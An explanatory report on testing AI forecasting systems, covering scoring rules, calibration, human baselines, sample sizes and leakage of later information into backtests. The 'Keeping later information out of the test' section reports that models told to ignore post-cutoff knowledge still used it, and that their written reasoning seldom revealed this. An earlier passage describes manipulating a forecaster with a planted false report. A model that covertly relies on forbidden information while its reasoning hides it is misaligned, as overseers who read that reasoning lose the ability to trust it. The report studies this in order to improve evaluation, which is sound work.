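# Testing whether AI forecasters can be trusted: accuracy, calibration and resistance to manipulation

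## What AI forecasters are and what tests of them must show

An AI forecaster uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a 60% chance that a ceasefire holds until March or a 7% chance that a bill becomes law this year. The simplest forecasters consist of a model and a prompt. Most of the accurate ones are larger programs that search for news, ask the model the same question several times and combine the answers.

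Specialists call this judgmental forecasting, as opposed to statistical forecasting, which fits a mathematical model to past numbers. Statistical forecasting works well until the evidence that matters is text. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a company that has modelled a property's value from comparable sales. A news article then reports that the foundations of a nearby building are shifting. A person can easily tell that this should lower the property's price, but it is hard to put into the model's equations.

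People have always done this kind of forecasting, but slowly and at some expense. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system drew on 212 sources, took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with an outstanding record gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can score any of the three forecasts before 2040, and forecasters who have read the same articles may share the same mistake. For now, the case for believing the 7% rests on the system's record on other questions.

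### The life of a question

A usable forecasting question needs a rule for settling it. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before May 1, 2023. The question comes with a background note (a frozen valve had stopped a launch on April 17), a set of dates and a rule that the answer is Yes if the rocket leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30. A rocket that exploded a minute into its flight would still count as a Yes. The question opened on April 17 and resolved, meaning its outcome was settled, on April 20.

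*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one run of an AI forecaster step by step. President Trump had ordered in January 2025 that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America, and the question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before July 1. Murphy ran the system after the fact, with filters to hide pages published after the forecast date. In each of at most ten steps, the model writes down a probability, the evidence for and against, and what is still unclear, then chooses whether to search, open a page, look up data, or submit a final number.

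The run started at 0.50 because the model had no information. Its first search showed that attempts to rename places have a poor record, and the estimate fell to 0.05. The model then opened a page on WorldAtlas and read about the executive order and that Google Maps had already changed its label, which raised the estimate to 0.65. The estimate stayed there through six more search steps. The ninth step showed that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which someone has to edit by hand, but the estimate didn't change until submission, when it dropped to 0.28 on the reasoning that static sites take one to three years to update. The outcome was No. Murphy notes that the last drop didn't come from a new search result, but from the model combining what it already had while composing its answer.

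The system ran the question five times independently. The other four runs missed the point about static maps and gave an average probability of about 0.64, so the mean of all five was 0.57. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The good run scores 0.08 and the mean scores 0.32, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

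Averaging scored worse than a coin toss here, but it is still a sound policy. Because squaring the error penalises large misses disproportionately, the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than those forecasts do on average. The spread that Murphy reports implies that the five runs scored roughly 0.36 on average, while their mean scored 0.32. Nobody could have known in advance which run would score best. On the 498 forecasts in one test set from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, Alur and colleagues scored 0.1182 with a single run per question and 0.1140 with the mean of ten. The median did equally well.

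More complex ways of combining forecasts have a less consistent record. Alur and colleagues add a supervisor, another model that reads the reasoning of all ten runs, finds where they disagree and searches for facts to resolve the disagreements. That brought the score to 0.1125, and a statistical correction that moves hedged probabilities away from 50% brought it to 0.1076. Murphy found that a supervisor of the same type did worse than the plain mean. The benefit of combining different models is also limited, because errors they share do not cancel out. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites work in which the leading models' forecasts were highly correlated.

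### Bare models and full systems

The system that Halawi and colleagues built follows a fixed sequence, whereas Murphy's chooses its next step, so each part's contribution is easier to see. A model first writes search queries, some directly from the question and some from sub-questions, which for an election might cover campaign finances or the state of the economy. News services return articles, and a cheaper model rates each one for relevance from its title and first 250 words, discards the poor matches and summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model, with instructions to restate the question, argue both sides, weigh the arguments and check the result against base rates, meaning how often events of that kind happen. The system produces six forecasts, three from a standard GPT-4 and three from a version that the researchers had trained further on forecasts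 that beat the human crowd. It combines them using a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes.

The full system scored 0.179. Without the specially trained model it scored 0.186, and without the news as well it scored 0.206, about the same as GPT-4 alone (0.208). Most of the improvement therefore came from reading the news.

Alur and colleagues saw a far larger effect in August 2025, on 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when their system answered. It scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is much worse than answering 50% every time. The sample is small, and the questions all closed within days, so recent news mattered a great deal. On the older ForecastBench questions, the same comparison gave only 0.1140 against 0.1230. The gain from search depends heavily on the questions, but in either case the score measures the whole system, not the model alone. A test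 of a bare model can badly underrate a product built on it, and a good score for the product is no evidence of how well an ordinary chatbot forecasts. The program around the model is called a scaffold. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models.

### The human yardsticks

A Brier score means little by itself. If the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, everybody scores close to the perfect score of zero. Testers therefore compare AI forecasters with people, and the result depends heavily on which people they choose and how answers are combined into one forecast.

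The least demanding comparison for an AI forecaster is with the general public. For the paper that introduced the benchmark *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) recruited 500 people through the survey site Prolific and Facebook advertisements. Each spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Every question got at least 40 answers, and the researchers scored the median.

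Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held in the early 2010s, with more than 200 questions on matters from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project, a team around the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won it. The project gave the name to its top 2%, who scored 30 to 40% better than its forecasters as a whole, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. For ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues engaged 39 superforecasters for nine days in 2024. Each first answered 20 questions alone, and about halfway through they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. On average eight people answered each question, and the median forecast was the one scored.

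Metaculus has its own professionals, called Pro Forecasters. It says that it chooses them based on their records over several years, that each has forecast on at least 176 questions that have since resolved, and that, by its own estimate, all have ranked in the top 0.1% on the platform.

A platform crowd consists of whoever chose to answer. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a running figure, the Community Prediction. Users do not trade, and Metaculus' *FAQ* calls the site a prediction aggregator rather than a prediction market. The crowd is still hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all forecasters beat that of the best five, ten or thirty.

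People on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs. Ignoring fees, a contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Prices respond quickly to news. When Elon Musk announced in June 2025 that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, the implied probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. ForecastBench uses "market" more loosely to include crowd forecasts from platforms without trading, such as Metaculus. Many AI forecasters receive the market price as an input, so a system that matches the market may have copied it.

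A comparison between AI and human forecasters depends on whether it uses individuals or groups, and on how it combines a group's answers. Alur and colleagues scored the public's answers on ForecastBench in two ways, getting 0.1450 with the median answer to each question and 0.1586 with the mean. For superforecasters the two scores were nearly equal. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark favours humans by comparing a model's single forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The complaint is fair for a bare model, but less so for a system that already averages ten runs. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament team, argues the opposite in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts,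 although teams that talk and revise do better. The discussion stage answers part of this objection, but nine days is not much time for revising. The choice between individuals and groups can even change who appears to be ahead. In the Metaculus contest of summer 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of the best bots was almost level with a team of ten Pros, though four of those Pros individually outranked every bot.

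### From Autocast to 2026

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, an early large test that combines 6,707 questions from three forecasting platforms with a news archive sorted by date. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd.

Two years later the system of Halawi and colleagues was right 71.5% of the time against 77.0% for the crowd, and its Brier score of 0.179 came near the crowd's 0.149. The machines had made real progress, but much less than the fall in the gap from 27 points to five and a half suggests. They had gained only six points, while the crowd's figure was 15 points lower. The two tests used different questions and took the crowd's forecasts at different times. Autocast used the crowd's last forecast before a question closed,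 when people know most. Halawi and colleagues compared the two sides at up to five dates, several of them soon after the question opened.

In the first ForecastBench round, in 2024, the best model scored 0.122 (lower is better), about level with the public's 0.121 and clearly behind the superforecasters' 0.096. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up, though the human figures were two years old. Some sceptics have also changed their views. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes this mostly to diligence. An AI forecaster can do in half an hour what would take a person a week, and one system worked through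 election results published in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with the company behind that system. His essay also lists faults, including overconfident reasoning and an inability to read some web pages.

### Accuracy, calibration and resistance to manipulation

All these comparisons measure accuracy, which is how close the probabilities come to what happened. Anyone who plans to act on a forecast also needs to know about the forecaster's calibration and resistance to manipulation, and a forecaster can have one of these three properties without the others.

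Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 40% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. This second forecaster is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a 40% forecast and never after a 20% one, but is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.21 (lower is better). The second forecaster is better at discrimination, which is the degree to which a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Someone who notices the pattern can tell exactly when it will rain, but someone who takes the forecasts at face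 value and carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 50% will never carry one.

Halawi and colleagues' system had a milder version of the first forecaster's problem. Its calibration was close to the crowd's, but it seldom gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was rightly almost certain that an event would not happen. This reduced its accuracy.

Resistance to manipulation means that a forecast changes little when somebody tries to distort it. Suppose a forecaster has been accurate and well calibrated on a thousand questions that nobody tried to influence. On the next question, a person with money at stake publishes a false report that a candidate has withdrawn. The forecaster finds the report in its search and lowers the candidate's chance of winning from 70% to 15%. Its earlier record could not have revealed this weakness, because none of the thousand questions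 involved an attack. Testers therefore have to supply a false report themselves and compare the forecasts made with and without it on the same question. A forecaster can also be safe from planted articles but useless. With search switched off, the Bridgewater system reads no news, and it did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

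## How probability forecasts are scored

A single outcome cannot show whether a 70% forecast was right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Testers therefore have to score many forecasts and average the results, and a badly chosen formula will reward forecasters for stating something other than what they believe. Meteorologists faced this problem long before anyone tested AI. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters were tempted into "playing the system", since it was often easier to predict how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. To remove this temptation, Brier proposed a score based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

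### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If the forecaster states a probability q, the Brier score will be (1 − q)² with a chance of 0.7 and q² with a chance of 0.3. Stating the honest 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. In general, when the forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is

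p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first part of the expected score. The second part is zero only when the stated probability equals the forecaster's belief. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the best expected score.

Many plausible formulas fail this test. Suppose testers used the distance between probability and outcome without squaring it. A forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Developers who tuned an AI forecaster on this score would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

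A proper scoring rule makes honest probabilities the best strategy only for forecasters who want to maximize their average score, or a reward proportional to it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction contests in a university mathematics department and explains that a winner-takes-all prize changes the incentives. A player in second place before the last few matches does best to exaggerate their probabilities and hope for luck. MacKay, who was leading the first contest, switched to cautious probabilities. These turned out to be nearly the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

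Reporting a median score instead of a mean also removes the protection. Someone who always says 0% or 100% and is right on 51 questions out of 100 has a median Brier score of zero. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, concludes that experts paid by Metaculus were far ahead of OpenAI's model o3, but compares the experts' median score on 157 questions (0.0225) with the model's mean on 334 (0.1352). The experts' mean was 0.1573. They answered only some of the questions, so the figures don't show who was better, but they give no support for a sixfold gap.

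### The logarithmic score and confident mistakes

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, or log score. It takes the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened and returns minus its natural logarithm. It is also strictly proper, and in this form lower is better. The two scores differ most in how they treat a confident mistake:

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log score |
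|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a wrong forecast made with 99.9% confidence only a little more than one made with 90% confidence. The log score penalizes it three times as heavily as the one made with 90%, and a single wrong forecast made with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. MacKay defends this with the example of a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. When one department switched to log scores, some players put 100% on wrong outcomes near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity (MacKay counts higher scores as better).

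The choice between the Brier and log scores matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% for risks that are really 1%, and another says 40% for events that are really 50% likely. The second forecaster's error has an expected Brier penalty more than 100 times as large as the first's, but on the log score it is only about one and a half times as large. An average Brier score is therefore a poor test of whether an AI forecaster underestimates the risk of unlikely disasters.

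The two rules can also rank forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that this may happen with any two proper rules when forecasters are imperfect, even with unlimited data. If 95 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who always said 99.9% gets a Brier score of 0.050 and beats one who always said 80%, who gets 0.070. The cautious forecaster wins on the log score, with 0.29 against 0.35. Both rankings are valid, and the choice of rule should depend on how much a missed 5% risk would harm the user.

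According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score and also bases its contests' peer score on it. Most research on AI forecasters reports Brier scores, and ForecastBench converts them into its Brier Index. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use that version, and halving their scores makes them comparable with those in this report.

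### What a Brier score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the Murphy whose forecasting system appears above) showed that a Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas for calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty. The tester first groups questions that received the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the share for the whole test, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all events that happened. It depends only on the questions and is greatest when half the events happen. Statisticians usually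 call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", which is confusing because a high reliability figure means poor calibration and "resolution" here does not mean settling a question.

Consider a forecaster who answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of them a probability of 0.8, and 35 of those events happen. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 happen. In all, 45 of the 100 events happen.

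- Calibration error: the events at 0.8 happened 70% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and those at 0.2 happened exactly 20% of the time. Half of 0.1² is 0.005.
- Discrimination: both groups lie 0.25 from the overall rate of 0.45, and 0.25² is 0.0625.
- Uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 is 0.2475.

The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475, or 0.19.

A forecaster that says 0.45 for all 100 questions, like the one that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, does not help the user tell likely events from unlikely ones. Its calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so it scores 0.2475.

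Siegert also interprets calibration error as how much a forecaster could have improved its score by relabelling its probabilities, and discrimination as how much the relabelled forecasts improve on always stating the overall rate. The first forecaster, for example, would have scored 0.185 if it had said 0.7 instead of 0.8. If that pattern of miscalibration is stable, a user can correct it by reading every 0.8 as 0.7. Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on forecast verification that relabelling can't improve discrimination, because it can't separate questions to which the forecaster gave the same number.

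Relabelling the forecasts is less certain to improve the score than the arithmetic suggests, because the shortfall could be due to chance. A forecaster whose 0.8 forecasts come true 80% of the time in the long run would still see 35 or fewer out of 50 come true about 6% of the time. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition, when computed from a limited record, overstates how good a score relabelling could achieve.

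Discrimination also doesn't depend on whether forecasts point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme example of a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to everything that happens and a 100% chance to everything that doesn't. This forecaster has the highest possible discrimination and a calibration error of 1.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

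A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated forecasts are. The tester sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of events that happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Brier's paper contains an early version in table form, based on 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave a chance below 20%, and only half the time when they gave 80% or more.

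Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average absolute gap between forecast and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it. Nel (2025) uses this standard formula in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. The forecaster in the example above has an error of 0.05, because half its forecasts are off by 0.1 and the rest are exact.

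Wide bins can hide mistakes. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for one set of events and 9% for another set of the same size, and 5% of each set happen. Both sets fall into the 0–10% bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%. The measured calibration error is zero, although the events forecast at 1% happened five times as often as stated. Siegert notes that if the forecasts within a bin vary, the three terms of Murphy's decomposition no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

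Narrow bins can instead overstate calibration error, because each contains few forecasts and the observed frequencies vary by chance. The formula ignores the sign of these random gaps, so they don't cancel out. A perfect forecaster with 200 questions spread evenly over ten bins would show an error of about 0.07 by chance alone. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated image classifiers and found that the bias was worst for the perfectly calibrated ones. They recommend bins with equal numbers of forecasts rather than equal widths, and found that the best number of bins grows with the sample. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a statistical model to the forecasts and outcomes. A calibration error means little unless the tester also reports the number of questions, the bins, and the error a perfect forecaster would show on the same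 test.

Even when the overall sample is good, the important part of the diagram can contain very few forecasts. In Nel's test of 300 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a probability above 90% only 20 times, and 14 of those events happened. Fourteen is too few for a well-calibrated forecaster averaging 95% in this bin, but with only 20 forecasts, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

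Pooling topics hides errors, as wide bins do. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 election events and 100 sports events, and 90 of the election events and 50 of the sports events happen. The combined frequency is exactly 70%, so the diagram looks perfect, but the sports forecasts are 20 points too high. Testers can check for this by drawing a diagram for each topic, but each bin then holds even fewer forecasts. Nel's 300 questions covered 13 categories, one of which, science and technology, had only one question.

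### Why every score needs a baseline

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without reading the questions if few of the events in a test happen. If only 10% happen, forecasting 10% every time scores 0.09, which is lower than the superforecasters' 0.096 in the first ForecastBench round. The simplest useful baseline is therefore the base rate, the share of the test's events that happened. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, a forecast beats this baseline only when its discrimination is larger than its calibration error.

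The Brier skill score expresses the improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the baseline's score. In the example of 100 questions, it is 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or 0.23, so the forecaster's error was 23% lower than the baseline's. A negative value means the user would have done better with the base rate.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much the choice of baseline can change how good a score looks. They gave six older models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or search. On about 1,500 questions that resolved in mid-2025 or later, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, comfortably better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.216, so over half of the Claude models' apparent advantage came from lopsided outcomes. The larger of two Qwen models was indistinguishable from the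 base rate at 0.210, and the smaller was worse at 0.234.

This baseline is slightly unfair to the forecaster because it uses the final frequency, which the forecaster can't know in advance. Brier recognized this in 1950 and calculated how much a wrong guess at the frequency would worsen the score. In a sample with rain on three days out of ten, always saying 30% scores 0.21 on today's scale and always saying 20% scores 0.22, so the advantage of hindsight is small.

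More often the overall base rate is too easy to beat. Suppose half the questions in a test concern long-shot bills, of which 10% pass, and half concern routine ones, of which 90% pass. A forecaster who gives the right rate for each type scores 0.09, against 0.25 for the overall base rate, without knowing anything else about individual bills. Siegert argues that the baseline should be whatever the user would rely on without the forecast, and illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures. On a relative of the Brier score for continuous quantities, the forecast had an error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the long-run average and 0.18 for a simple formula based on the previous summer. Its advantage over the formula was only half its advantage over the average.

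On questions with an active prediction market, a forecaster can fall back on the market price. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the market's, so that a system that copies the price scores zero.

Baselines don't make scores from different tests interchangeable. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, a difference several times larger than the gap between any two Claude models' overall scores. A developer could therefore improve a headline score far more by changing the mix of questions than by changing the model. MacKay goes further, arguing that scores from tournaments with different events can't be compared fairly. ForecastBench tries to reduce this problem by adjusting scores for difficulty.

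### How many questions a ranking needs

Luck has a large effect on forecasting scores. MacKay considers questions that are all true coin flips. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores 0.25. Another forecaster is off by ten points each time and can expect to score 0.26. On a single question, luck typically moves the second forecaster's score by 0.1, ten times the expected difference between the two forecasters. Luck's effect on the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

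Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated tournaments using the log score and events with probabilities spanning 0 to 1. One forecaster always gave the true probability, and the other was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The noisy forecaster won about 24% of tournaments with 50 questions, and one with twice as much noise won about 8%. Lu cites the 24% figure when discussing an earlier study in which a group of language models rivalled a human crowd on about 30 questions. Real contests are harder to judge because no forecaster is perfect, and the closer two forecasters are in skill, the more often the worse one wins.

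Testers can remove some of the noise with a paired comparison, in which they give both forecasters the same questions and average the differences between their scores on each question. A surprising outcome that hurts both forecasters equally then cancels out. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192, each with a 95% margin of error of about 0.01. The newer model was reliably worse on this test even though those ranges overlap. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the set of questions at random and recalculated the paired difference, its 95% range excluded zero.

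Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions a paired comparison with the market needs. They assume that the forecaster typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points, that the events are close to coin flips, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of questions is then roughly 0.139 divided by the square of the advantage in Brier score, which is about 350 for an advantage of 0.02, about 1,400 for 0.01, and over 5,500 for 0.005. Comparing two forecasters who usually agree takes fewer questions, because luck has less effect on the difference between their scores. But the supervisor in Bridgewater's system improved the system's Brier score by only 0.0015 on 498 forecasts, and a test of that size could reliably detect such a gain only if the forecasts with and without the supervisor typically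 differed by one or two percentage points.

These calculations treat each question as independent evidence, but several questions often depend on the same event. Lu's set included groups of questions on whether US inflation would fall below 2%, between 2% and 3%, or above 3%. The same published figure resolves every question in such a group, so a forecaster who is lucky on one is likely to be lucky on the rest. If 350 questions came in 50 groups of seven, and the results within each group always matched, the test would contain only 50 independent results. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each group, the standard correction gives the equivalent of about 160. The same problem arises when dozens of questions depend on one election or war. Testers can allow for this by resampling whole groups instead of single questions, or by limiting the number of questions from each source, as Nel did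 by allowing at most two from any recurring series.

Large contests add another difficulty, because more entrants make it more likely that a less accurate forecaster will win by luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same good score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous notes that the simulation also leaves out the tendency of real contestants to make the same mistakes because they read the same evidence.

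*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a leaderboard's ability to distinguish AI models depends on both the number of questions and the number of comparisons. If 20 systems are each exactly as good as the market, and a tester checks each one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one appears to beat the market is 64% when their errors are independent. The chance is lower when the systems make similar mistakes, as language models do. The usual safeguard is to divide the 5% by the number of systems, which raises the number of questions needed to detect an advantage of 0.02 from about 350 to about 750. The same problem arises when a developer tries 20 prompts and publishes only the best score, and readers can't correct for it unless they know about the other 19. Testing the winner again on new questions avoids the problem, because luck in the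 first round doesn't carry over to the second.

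## Keeping later information out of the test

Detecting a small advantage can take more than a thousand questions, and a tester who asks them today may wait months to learn the outcomes. By then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which an AI forecaster answers questions about past events as if they had not happened yet. A backtest can score hundreds of forecasts within a day, and developers can repeat it whenever they change a prompt or a new model comes out.

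Backtesting is routine in finance, where a trading formula uses only the data that the tester supplies. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests human traders, because a trader can't forget how the Brexit vote went. Language models can't forget either, but their training data ends at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and testers can ask about events after it. The result is valid only if no information from after the forecast date leaks to the forecaster. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined earlier studies and found signs of leakage through models' training data, search engines and the choice of questions. They also warn of leakage when developers tune a system on the same period they use to test it.

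### Training data past the stated cutoff

Developers publish a cutoff to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the model saw nothing later, and some of the user feedback they train it on may be more recent. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met China's leader Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly described a meeting in San Francisco on November 15. They caution that the model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. The standing instructions that companies add to their chatbots can also contain later information. Those for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although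 the model's cutoff was November 2024.

The strictest remedy is to test a model only on events that happened after its release, since developers rarely alter a model after that. A less strict one is to exclude events from the first few months after the stated cutoff. Either rule leaves few questions for the newest models, because the time between cutoff and release has been shrinking. If companies start updating their models continuously, backtesting may become impossible.

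Some researchers have tried to make older questions usable by telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models on 201 Metaculus questions that resolved before any of the models' cutoffs and 276 that resolved after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, where they did little better than always forecasting 50%. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for a model to suppress.

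Two checks point to leakage rather than to the newer questions being harder. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243). The second check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both.

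Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect its use of later information. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited votes in Turkey and Hungary that it was not supposed to use. But such references were rare. Models trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning avoided any mention of later events in 98.8% of their explanations, yet they still had a larger unexplained advantage on the old questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067).

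### Tests for look-ahead bias

Economists call this problem look-ahead bias. One way to detect it is to ask a model for something nobody could work out from the material provided. Sarkar and Vafa, in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, had models predict election winners from candidates' biographies and predict companies' later risks from their earnings calls. They found evidence of look-ahead bias in both tasks.

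Two economists at the Bank of Russia devised a test that works for any economic series. In *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), they give a model the same figures twice and change only the date. One prompt gives today's date as May 15, 2005, along with the US interest rate, growth and inflation at that time. The other gives the same figures but today's date as February 15, 2030. Both tell the model to ignore everything it knows from after May 2002 and ask for the interest rate a year ahead. A model that followed the instruction to ignore later information would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should not differ.

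Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and did the same for growth and inflation. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed the test. Forecasts under the true and fake dates differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model made lower forecasts under the true date, mainly because it then treated the figures as the start of a recession.

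This does not prove that the models used knowledge of what happened next, because the test sets the cutoff three years before the forecast date, and any real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the crisis. The models also failed a second version, which moves the cutoff up to the forecast date. In one case Qwen3 explained an inflation forecast dated August 2008 by the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which is clearly leakage. But a model can also fail the second version because it knows the news of August 2008 in detail. Eliseev and Seleznev call this context bias. It makes a backtest misleading even when the model doesn't know the outcome, because the model won't have such detailed knowledge of the present when it makes a real forecast.

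A model could also fail just because it reacts to the year 2030. The economists checked this by varying only the fake date, and the forecasts usually changed much less than when they replaced the true date with a fake one. A model could also pass despite using later knowledge, since using it under both dates could produce matching forecasts.

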